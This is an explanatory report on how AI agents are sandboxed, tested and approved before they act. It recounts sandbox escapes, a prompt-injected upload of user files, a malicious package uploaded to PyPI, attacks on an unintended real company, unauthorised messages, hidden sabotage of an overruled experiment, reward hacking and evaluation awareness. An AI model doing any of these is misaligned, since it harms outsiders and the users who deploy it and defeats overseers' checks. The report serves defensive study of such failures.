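Customers may permit such sites without meaning to. Codex's preset list of "Common dependencies" includes GitHub, GitLab and several package registries. Anthropic's hosted agents have a similar option for installing packages. A customer who turns it on to install Python software also gives the agent access to the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Anthropic can change the list. An agent still needs a login to publish on most of these sites, so it makes sense to keep logins out of the sandbox even when the network rule looks strict.

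When limited networking is on, Anthropic's hosted agents also use a single list of allowed sites, set by the customer, for both their web search and fetch tools and the commands they run in the sandbox. A customer who adds a discussion forum so that the agent can read it might inadvertently give it a way to submit replies from the terminal.

An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, showed that even a developer's own service can be unsafe to put on an allowlist. Cowork has to contact Anthropic to function, so its sandbox permitted that connection. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that an agent allowed to reach a site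 can use everything the site offers. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

A similar idea can make access to GitHub much safer. Claude Code's cloud version sends GitHub requests through a dedicated proxy, described in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Requests to GitHub's programming interface can reach only projects that someone has attached to the session, and the agent can upload code only to the branch it is working on. If the invoicing company's project were attached but the library's were not, the agent's built-in GitHub tools could not comment in the library's thread.

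However, this proxy is separate from the general network setting. Even if the customer sets network access to "None", the agent can still carry out GitHub operations on the attached projects, including work with pull requests. If one of those projects is public, the agent can therefore still publish by opening a pull request. Connected tools also keep working, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

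### Default settings in current products

The defaults below apply to customers' agents and not to the developers' own tests.

| Product | On by default | Customer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a customer's computer | File limits, no network for commands, cached search | Any network access, and a filter for it |
| Codex in the cloud | No internet after setup | Any internet access, the list of sites, and whether to permit only reading requests |
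| Claude's hosted agents | A separate sandbox for each session; open internet in mid-2026 | Limited networking and the list of sites |
| Claude Code on a customer's computer | No sandbox | The sandbox, and settings that prevent exceptions |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A preset list that includes GitHub and package registries | A shorter list or no general network access |
| Chrome's agent | A check on which sites are relevant to the task | No list; Chrome selects the sites |
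| OpenShell | No outbound connections | Permitted sites and programs, and enforcement of rules about methods |

Codex starts with strict settings, but a customer can undo most of the protection with one change. If the customer turns on network access for commands, that access is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate filter. The filter grants no access by itself, and when both are on, it blocks every outside site until the customer allows specific ones. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the guide to a newer system still in beta, likewise says network access is off by default and advises most customers who enable it to add rules for individual sites.

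Claude's hosted agents seem to start at the other extreme. When the security company Pluto Security tested them in mid-2026, it found that they had full outbound access by default. In June, the first example in Anthropic's setup guide also used unrestricted networking. The November version uses and recommends limited networking, which helps new customers who copy the example but not companies still using settings they copied from the old one. Commands in these sandboxes also run without approval by default, so an agent could submit a form before anyone had seen it.

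On a customer's own computer, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Once turned on, the sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed sites, and Claude Code usually asks before a command connects to a new one. If the sandbox fails to start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the customer has set it to exit instead. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, which in some permission modes requires no approval. Administrators can disable these retries and make the list of sites binding, but turning on the sandbox does not do either automatically.

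OpenShell refuses all outbound connections by default, and its rules can specify which program may contact which site, so that a package installer can reach a registry, for example, while other programs cannot. The basic rule for allowing a site does not inspect individual requests, so a customer who wants read-only access must turn on inspection. At first, inspection only records violations and lets the requests through, and blocking them requires another setting. Nvidia recommends starting in the recording mode to check that the rules are correct, but until the customer switches to blocking, the agent can still post comments that the rules forbid.

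NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes how its NemoClaw package runs OpenClaw agents under OpenShell. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted site, the software prompts the operator to allow or block it. This could have helped with an agent that went to a wiki outside its task. It probably would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, because GitHub and the agent's blog were part of its assigned work, so the operator would have had to allow them.

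Preset lists can also be on by default. GitHub starts its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, which gives customers some protection without any setup. However, the firewall always permits the connections Copilot needs to interact with GitHub, the site where a coding agent is most likely to post.

### How Chrome separates reading from acting

A browser agent needs a different approach because customers use it on live websites, often while logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the agent may only read pages on one group of sites but may read, click and type on another. For example, an agent could read recipes on several sites but fill a shopping basket on only one.

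For each task, Chrome decides which sites belong in each group. If the agent proposes a new site, an AI model checks whether it is relevant. This model does not see the contents of web pages, which makes it harder for a malicious page to influence the decision. The browser's software can then enforce the decision by withholding pages or blocking actions, but the decision itself may be wrong because the model can make mistakes.

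Chrome's first version was simpler and tracked only the sites on which the agent could both read and act. Parker expected Google to adjust the system as it learned how the restrictions affected users. That account is a year old, and Chrome may have changed since. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* found in early 2026 tests that several agent browsers relied on the agent to resist prompt injection to keep sites separate, and that Chrome had the preconditions for the same weakness.

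Even a perfect version would still allow the PDF comment if the engineer had asked a browser agent to use GitHub. The site is relevant to the task, and the agent might need to click and type there to search the threads. As another safeguard, Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before sending messages or taking other consequential actions. The pause isn't guaranteed, because Google uses AI models as well as fixed checks to decide when to interrupt.

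### What a sandbox guarantee depends on

A developer can reasonably say that a sandboxed agent cannot reach a certain site if the customer has configured the sandbox correctly, the software enforcing it works, and the agent has no other route to the site. Each of these conditions has failed in practice.

In Anthropic's PyPI case, a configuration mistake left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had relied almost entirely on correct settings when it needed several protections. It later reviewed its recent tests and found other sandbox mistakes that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of an outside system.

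Sandbox software can also have faults. One allowed OpenAI's NanoGPT pull request, and another appeared in September 2026 during the training of a different agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent found a gap in a supposedly offline sandbox and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and ending the run by hand took more than two hours. The queries were trivial, but a customer's agent could have sent private data through the same gap.

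This happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI designed the sandbox, trained the model and had staff watching for escapes, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. But a model in training may test its environment far more persistently than a customer's agent looking up a software fault.

The widely used isolation software in Anthropic's products has been dependable, but in the Cowork case a proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed. Customers who write their own filters should therefore probably worry more about those filters than about the underlying virtual machine.

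Open routes are harder to spot because the sandbox may be working as designed. A connected tool, a permitted site that accepts public content, or a command that runs outside the sandbox can make the network rule irrelevant. Pluto Security tried several ways around limited networking in Claude's hosted agents, and none worked. But it noted that the sandbox may also reach some of Anthropic's own systems, so the customer's list of permitted sites doesn't include everything the agent can connect to.

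### Why developers trust isolation but do not rely on it alone

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that with sandboxing in Claude Code, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". However, Anthropic's current documentation says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary" and that allowing access to a broad site such as GitHub can let data leave the sandbox. Customers should plan around the later wording.

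There is still good evidence for preferring a sandbox to the model's judgement. Anthropic's guide for hosted agents states that "Model behavior is not a security control". In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the prompt came from the user, nothing in it looked like an outside attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would work in this situation.

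Yet OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not rely on sandboxing alone either. A network rule works regardless of what leads the model to post, but it cannot screen comments on a site that the agent is supposed to use. The software enforcing the rule may also have an undiscovered flaw. For its own persistent agents, OpenAI therefore combines the Codex sandbox with automated review, separate agent identities and monitoring.

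Extra layers of control help most when they fail for different reasons. A read-only GitHub token can stop an agent from posting a comment even if someone has mistakenly allowed network access to GitHub, and a network block can stop an edit to a wiki that requires no token. A second network filter would add very little if it used the same incorrect list as the first.

Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to check the sandbox before every test. It also asks them to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. Most customers don't need to go that far, but they can ask the agent to contact a harmless site that the sandbox should block. In Claude Code, the agent has to run the command itself, because commands that a person types in the same window usually run outside the sandbox and could make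 a working sandbox look broken.

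## Controlled tests of whether agents overstep their instructions

A customer can check a network rule with a single request to a blocked site, because the rule either stops the request or lets it through. A model's judgement is harder to check because the same model may ask before posting on one run and post without asking on the next. Researchers therefore run an agent many times in a prepared situation and count how often it does something it shouldn't, which gives a failure rate that the reported cases don't provide.

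An agent that does nothing will never post anything, so these tests need careful scoring. ST-WebAgentBench (2024), an early benchmark for web agents, gave credit only when an agent finished its task without breaking rules, such as those on user consent. The safety score in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for coding agents, excludes cases where the agent failed at harmless work or refused to do it, so an agent can get a high safety score and still be of little use.

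Most of the best-documented tests from 2026 measure behaviour close to unrequested posting, such as leaving a sandbox, sending unauthorised messages or cheating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, lists what the company tested for the system cards (safety reports) of its GPT-6.2 models, including whether agents bypass an explicit denial, exceed their permissions or expose sensitive data in realistic office work. OpenAI also uses "auditor" agents to search for failures, changing the task each time according to how the model responded. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries. They are useful for finding what a model might do, but the rates they produce are probably higher than in ordinary use because the auditor is trying to find failures.

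### Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI scenario

After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and tested eight models in it. Each model got a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by leaving the permitted systems for what looked like the open internet. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a package with a hidden back door, deceived a person, or broke into an outsider's system.

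Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The table also gives results from a second test, in which the models worked on ordinary programming, data and system maintenance tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the rerun | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
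| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in its caption as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The second test is more relevant to customers because nobody had asked the models to attack anything. Mythos 5.1 did very well on it but took a severely harmful action in a third of the PyPI reruns, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

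The 82% covers several kinds of harm, and it comes from a test in which the auditor was pushing for a failure and the task was impossible to complete honestly. It therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would upload malicious packages during ordinary tasks. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' agents face conditions like those in the test.

In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually took the whole environment for a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and dismissed the people as bots or actors. Nothing in the tests was in fact real, so the models might have behaved better on a real site. That possibility is not very reassuring for Mythos 5, which had also called the internet a simulation while attacking real systems.

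Anthropic got around part of this problem by replaying the transcript of the real incident up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, then letting each model choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But each model took only one step, continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun. A model might never have reached that point on its own, or it might have held back once and then tried something else.

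### What a clear prohibition changed

In another replay, Anthropic tested whether a model oversteps because it misunderstands its situation or because nobody has told it to stop. In the original incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company in an exercise when it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that one too. Anthropic replayed the discovery, adding different evidence, and counted how often the model then used the real company's system in any way, including just reading pages.

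| Added evidence | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading |
| A forceful note in the user's message prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition in the user's message worked every time. This result is more encouraging for customers than the NanoGPT case, in which a clear instruction failed. It suggests that adding "do not post comments" to any task is worthwhile.

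It doesn't guarantee that the sentence will work, since Anthropic knew exactly which action its note had to prevent. An agent may also read a prohibition too broadly. OpenAI describes one of its own agents that disabled security alerts after being told not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

### Messages that nobody asked for

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that come closer to unrequested posts, because in some of them the agent could write to people. In one invented scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. At his request, it sends investors a notice about their final payout. It later finds records suggesting that he has hidden a $35,000 payment to himself.

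In one run, the agent passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it wrote to the investors and warned them not to rely on the notice. In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice or helped the founder cover up the payment.

Many people would sympathise with the agent that warned the investors, but the customer had not asked for or approved the message and had tried to prevent it. Honest companies also have files that look suspicious to someone who has seen only some of them, so an agent willing to warn outsiders about a real fraud may well send the same warning when there is no fraud.

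Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each in a scenario at a fictional AI research project, and GPT-5.5 judged all 240 transcripts. The agent had objected to an experiment. In the transcript they describe in detail, the project lead had overruled the agent and restricted its right to post in a discussion channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, each of the other 11 models made unauthorised changes and told the team about them.

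With only 20 runs per model, these numbers are rough. Opus 4.7 intervened in two runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they searched for a scenario that produced failures and tuned it mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that looks safe in this scenario might fail in a different one.

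### Cheating rates in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched at the start of December 2026, compares a larger set of current models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is known as "reward hacking". Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times, so each score is based on at least 125 runs. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

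| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

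These rates do not measure how often agents post publicly. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage and deletes a large file that another team is still using. That is a serious mistake, but nothing becomes public. A model could also score well and still comment on a GitHub thread, since a helpful comment isn't cheating.

There is still some evidence that cheating and overstepping are connected. Anthropic simulated a simple version of the Hugging Face break-in, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. A customer choosing between a model that cheats in 1% of runs and one that cheats in 60% would be sensible to choose the first, but that model won't necessarily make 60 times fewer unrequested posts.

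The exact scores depend heavily on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's tests, but on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, according to tentative results in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

The tracker has a separate benchmark for prompt injection, the other main cause of unrequested posts. Fakti.bg lists attack success rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for any agent that reads text written by strangers.

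### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The usual worry is that a model behaves well in the test and worse in real use, so the test makes it look safer than it is.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in a safety test and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real-use cases came from de-identified Codex records.

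The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Infobae reports that they respected warnings in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, the figure fell to 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warning as a planted trick and deliberately ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation experimentally. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

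These results suggest that some tests exaggerate how often a customer's agent will ignore a restriction. But the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. The models also mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, so an agent doing a customer's actual work may sometimes act as if its actions have no real effects.

In other tests, by contrast, models misbehaved less when they suspected or were told that they were being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't. peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1,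 fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice's result may be less at odds with the OpenAI study than it looks. The added line told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters. *V³AST-Bench* describes a similar split, in which agents that think someone is measuring their performance may take more risks to finish, and agents that suspect a safety test may refuse harmless work. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes two kinds of awareness with opposite effects on behaviour, and warns that a model's overall rate of awareness can change without the part that matters for safety changing with it.

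A customer therefore can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and developers don't always give enough information to attempt a correction. cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% in three earlier models. cheema criticizes the card for offering little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

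The scores are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI says models that did better in its test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in production, even though the test did not accurately predict the rates there.

### Short tasks and unfamiliar settings

A test can also miss a failure by ending too early. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox before it opened the NanoGPT pull request, so a 20-minute test would have missed the failure. OpenAI admits that its existing tests had not captured the problems it saw once staff started using the model. It turned those incidents into new tests and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging evidence that tests can predict behaviour, although OpenAI wrote these tests only after the failures had occurred.

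Anthropic's testing had a similar gap. Before the PyPI incident, it had never tested agents on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the rules. It now plans tests with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents working together.

Anthropic had earlier discounted a warning sign when choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first version included tasks in which the right response to a genuine obstacle was to accept failure and stop. Training for the second left out those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Customers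 also prefer agents that get on with the job, and an agent that has learned to ask fewer questions is probably less likely to ask before it posts.

The settings in a test may be more or less permissive than a customer's. *V³AST-Bench* lets its agents make decisions without a person and does not use the stricter safety modes of their harnesses. A company that requires approvals might therefore see fewer failures, while one that has given its agent a full GitHub token and a logged-in browser might see more.

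One remedy is to test models on real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes taking de-identified conversations from a recent model and having the new model continue them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers tried this with four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a problem changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. When asked whether they were being tested, models recognised the standard tests at least 98.9% of the time.

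Agents are harder to replay than chats because the new model may call a tool that the old one never used. OpenAI has another model make up the tool's response, but acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that posts a comment in such a replay gets a made-up confirmation, and no maintainer replies.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

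Suppose a developer avoids all these problems, runs its agent on 1,000 independent tasks and sees no unrequested posts. If the agent's true rate of unrequested posting were 0.3% of tasks, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so the developer can rule out rates above roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence.

The true rate might be zero, but it might also be close to 0.3%, or 3,000 unrequested posts per million similar tasks. For tests of more than about 30 runs, the upper limit on the true rate is close to 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

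| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Posts per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Lynch and colleagues report that ten of their 12 models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in a combined 200 runs. But each of the ten had only 20 runs, so any one of them could have a true sabotage rate of up to 14% in that scenario.

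Verifying a strong promise about an agent's behavior takes a very large test. If a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year and wants at most a 5% chance of even one unrequested post in that year, the true rate would have to be no more than about one in 195,000 tasks. Showing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 584,000 runs without an unrequested post. A large developer could perhaps afford that for short tasks, but it would be very expensive for tasks that take several hours, and the test would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

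The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the customer's work. Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't ensure this. For example, an agent might always post when it meets one kind of task, which makes up 2% of the customer's work, and never post otherwise. A developer that picked ten tasks at random from that work and ran each 100 times would also have 1,000 runs, but it would have an 82% chance of missing the problem. If it did, the true rate would be almost seven times the limit it calculated.

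Small tests reveal common failures much better than they rule out rare ones. The invoicing company could copy the PDF thread into a private project, give its agent a comment tool that only records what it receives, and run the task 50 times. If the agent tried to comment in 20 runs, the company would know within a day that it had to change the permissions. If it never tried, the true rate for that task could still be as high as about 6%.

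## Measured reliability of human and automated approval

A company that can't rule out a 6% failure rate can still have a person or an automated reviewer check each post before it goes out. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or refuses an agent's proposed action before it runs. In Anthropic's largest comparison, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and its automated reviewer stopped about nine in ten. Even with the automated reviewer, a customer whose agent is very active has a good chance of an unwanted post.

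### What the person sees, and what a refusal does

When a setting requires approval, the harness holds the tool call and asks the user to approve it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks even before it reads from an app. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking but requires approval for any change. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that ChatGPT rates as low-risk, and "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts.

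Either of the first two settings would have shown the engineer the PDF comment. Under the third, the outcome would have depended on how ChatGPT rated the comment. OpenAI lists emails, messages and comments among the actions that may need extra review, but it doesn't promise that they will get it.

The approval card names the app and describes the proposed action, and some requests are more specific. ChatGPT can send text messages from a Mac, and by default it asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). For purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, OpenAI's *Release notes* describe a stricter step in which the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. A scan takes more effort than a click, but the user can still confirm without reading the details. For the user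 to catch the client's name in the PDF comment, the card would have to show the whole text, because the name is deep in the error output.

If the user declines to approve an action, ChatGPT doesn't perform it. After a denial, xAI's agent, Grok Bot, also won't try that action or ask about it again until the user sends another message, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. If nobody answers a request from background work, it expires after 30 minutes and the bot does nothing.

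When one approach is blocked, Codex and Claude Code in their automated modes look for another way to finish the task. This saves time, but it can lead an agent to use a public site. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer refused and asked the user what to do.

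### Which products ask before publishing

| Product | Usual check before a post or message | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Depends on the setting and the rated risk | Ask before everything, or allow more; workspace rules may limit the choice |
| Claude in Chrome | Automated review, by default in the newer side panel | Approve each action by hand, or skip all approvals |
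| OpenAI's dots | Built-in rules and a separate check | Custom Rules that loosen or tighten them |
| Grok Bot | Automated review, with a card when it finds a reason to ask | "Ask first" rules, or no review at all |

ChatGPT's workspace agents ask for approval before every write action by default, while Google's agent in its Chrome browser only tries to pause before it sends a message.

During the pilot of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing content, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic's current *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists the actions that always need a person's permission: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Publishing is not among them. Anthropic does tell users to stay close, or to approve by hand, when Claude sends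 messages in their name.

Users can also approve more than they intended. The newer side panel offers "Allow all for this website" next to "Allow this time only". An engineer who picks the first so that Claude can read a GitHub thread has probably also allowed it to comment there. Anthropic bans some actions in every mode, including creating accounts, which would prevent the agent from posting through an account it registers itself. The guide doesn't explain whether software or training enforces the ban.

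OpenAI's dots work across a user's apps and have their own cloud computer and browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that they start with built-in rules on when to act alone and when to ask, and that users can write Custom Rules for particular actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

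The firmest restriction applies when a dot works without being asked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help page, which says the tools for this "proactive research" cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Neither the dot nor a Custom Rule can override these limits. Once the user assigns a task, however, the dot can use its browser and computer. It also shares its plugin permissions with ChatGPT and Codex, so a setting that someone loosened months ago for an ordinary chat may now apply to an agent that works all day.

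Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a dot never to send a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients, and to ask before submitting forms. This sensible advice would cover something like the false police tip, but the article warns that a privacy instruction isn't the same as restricting access. Grok Bot's "Ask first" rules are firmer in principle, because matching actions always stop for approval. However, users write those rules in plain words, so software still has to recognise that an action matches. xAI says its review is model-based and should not replace narrow permissions, and it advises customers to keep requiring approval for sending and publishing.

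### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and the company's August figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful person would accept them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To test whether people read the requests, someone has to include one that they should refuse.

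Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

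Testers got worse with practice, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat.

A person adds little as a second check on the reviewer. The reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed also seem to have been harder for people to spot.

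The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make automated review the default. The gap is so large that these factors are unlikely to reverse it, at least for reviewers who behave like the testers.

Evidence from real use also favours automated review, but it is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow it to analyse their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

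Many people avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can do almost anything, including send a web request, so such a rule can approve a public post that the user never sees.

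People may be better at judging posts than the dangerous commands tested in the study, because a draft comment is ordinary text, whereas a terminal command can be hard to read even for a programmer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to engage with some kinds of request. Asking for approval less often should also help, but probably not enough by itself, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

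Some customers already reserve human review for messages to other people. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses automated review for all his coding but reads each pull request review himself before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set his agent's reviewer not to approve Slack messages or emails. If a company is worried about public posts, having a person check outgoing messages is a better use of their time than having them answer fifty prompts about terminal commands.

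### OpenAI's Auto-review

With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent replaces the user in approving or refusing actions that the Codex sandbox doesn't permit. It considers the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI gave this role to a separate agent because an agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

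Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. With only three requests, long unattended tasks are practical and the user can read each request properly.

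Most of these actions never reached the reviewer, so control still depends heavily on the sandbox. With network access off, a command that tries to post a comment has to leave the sandbox, and Auto-review checks it. If the customer has turned on network access for commands, the same command can post the comment from inside the sandbox without review.

OpenAI measured *recall*, the share of unwanted actions that a reviewer catches, mostly on invented cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection led an agent to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says Auto-review allowed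 most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

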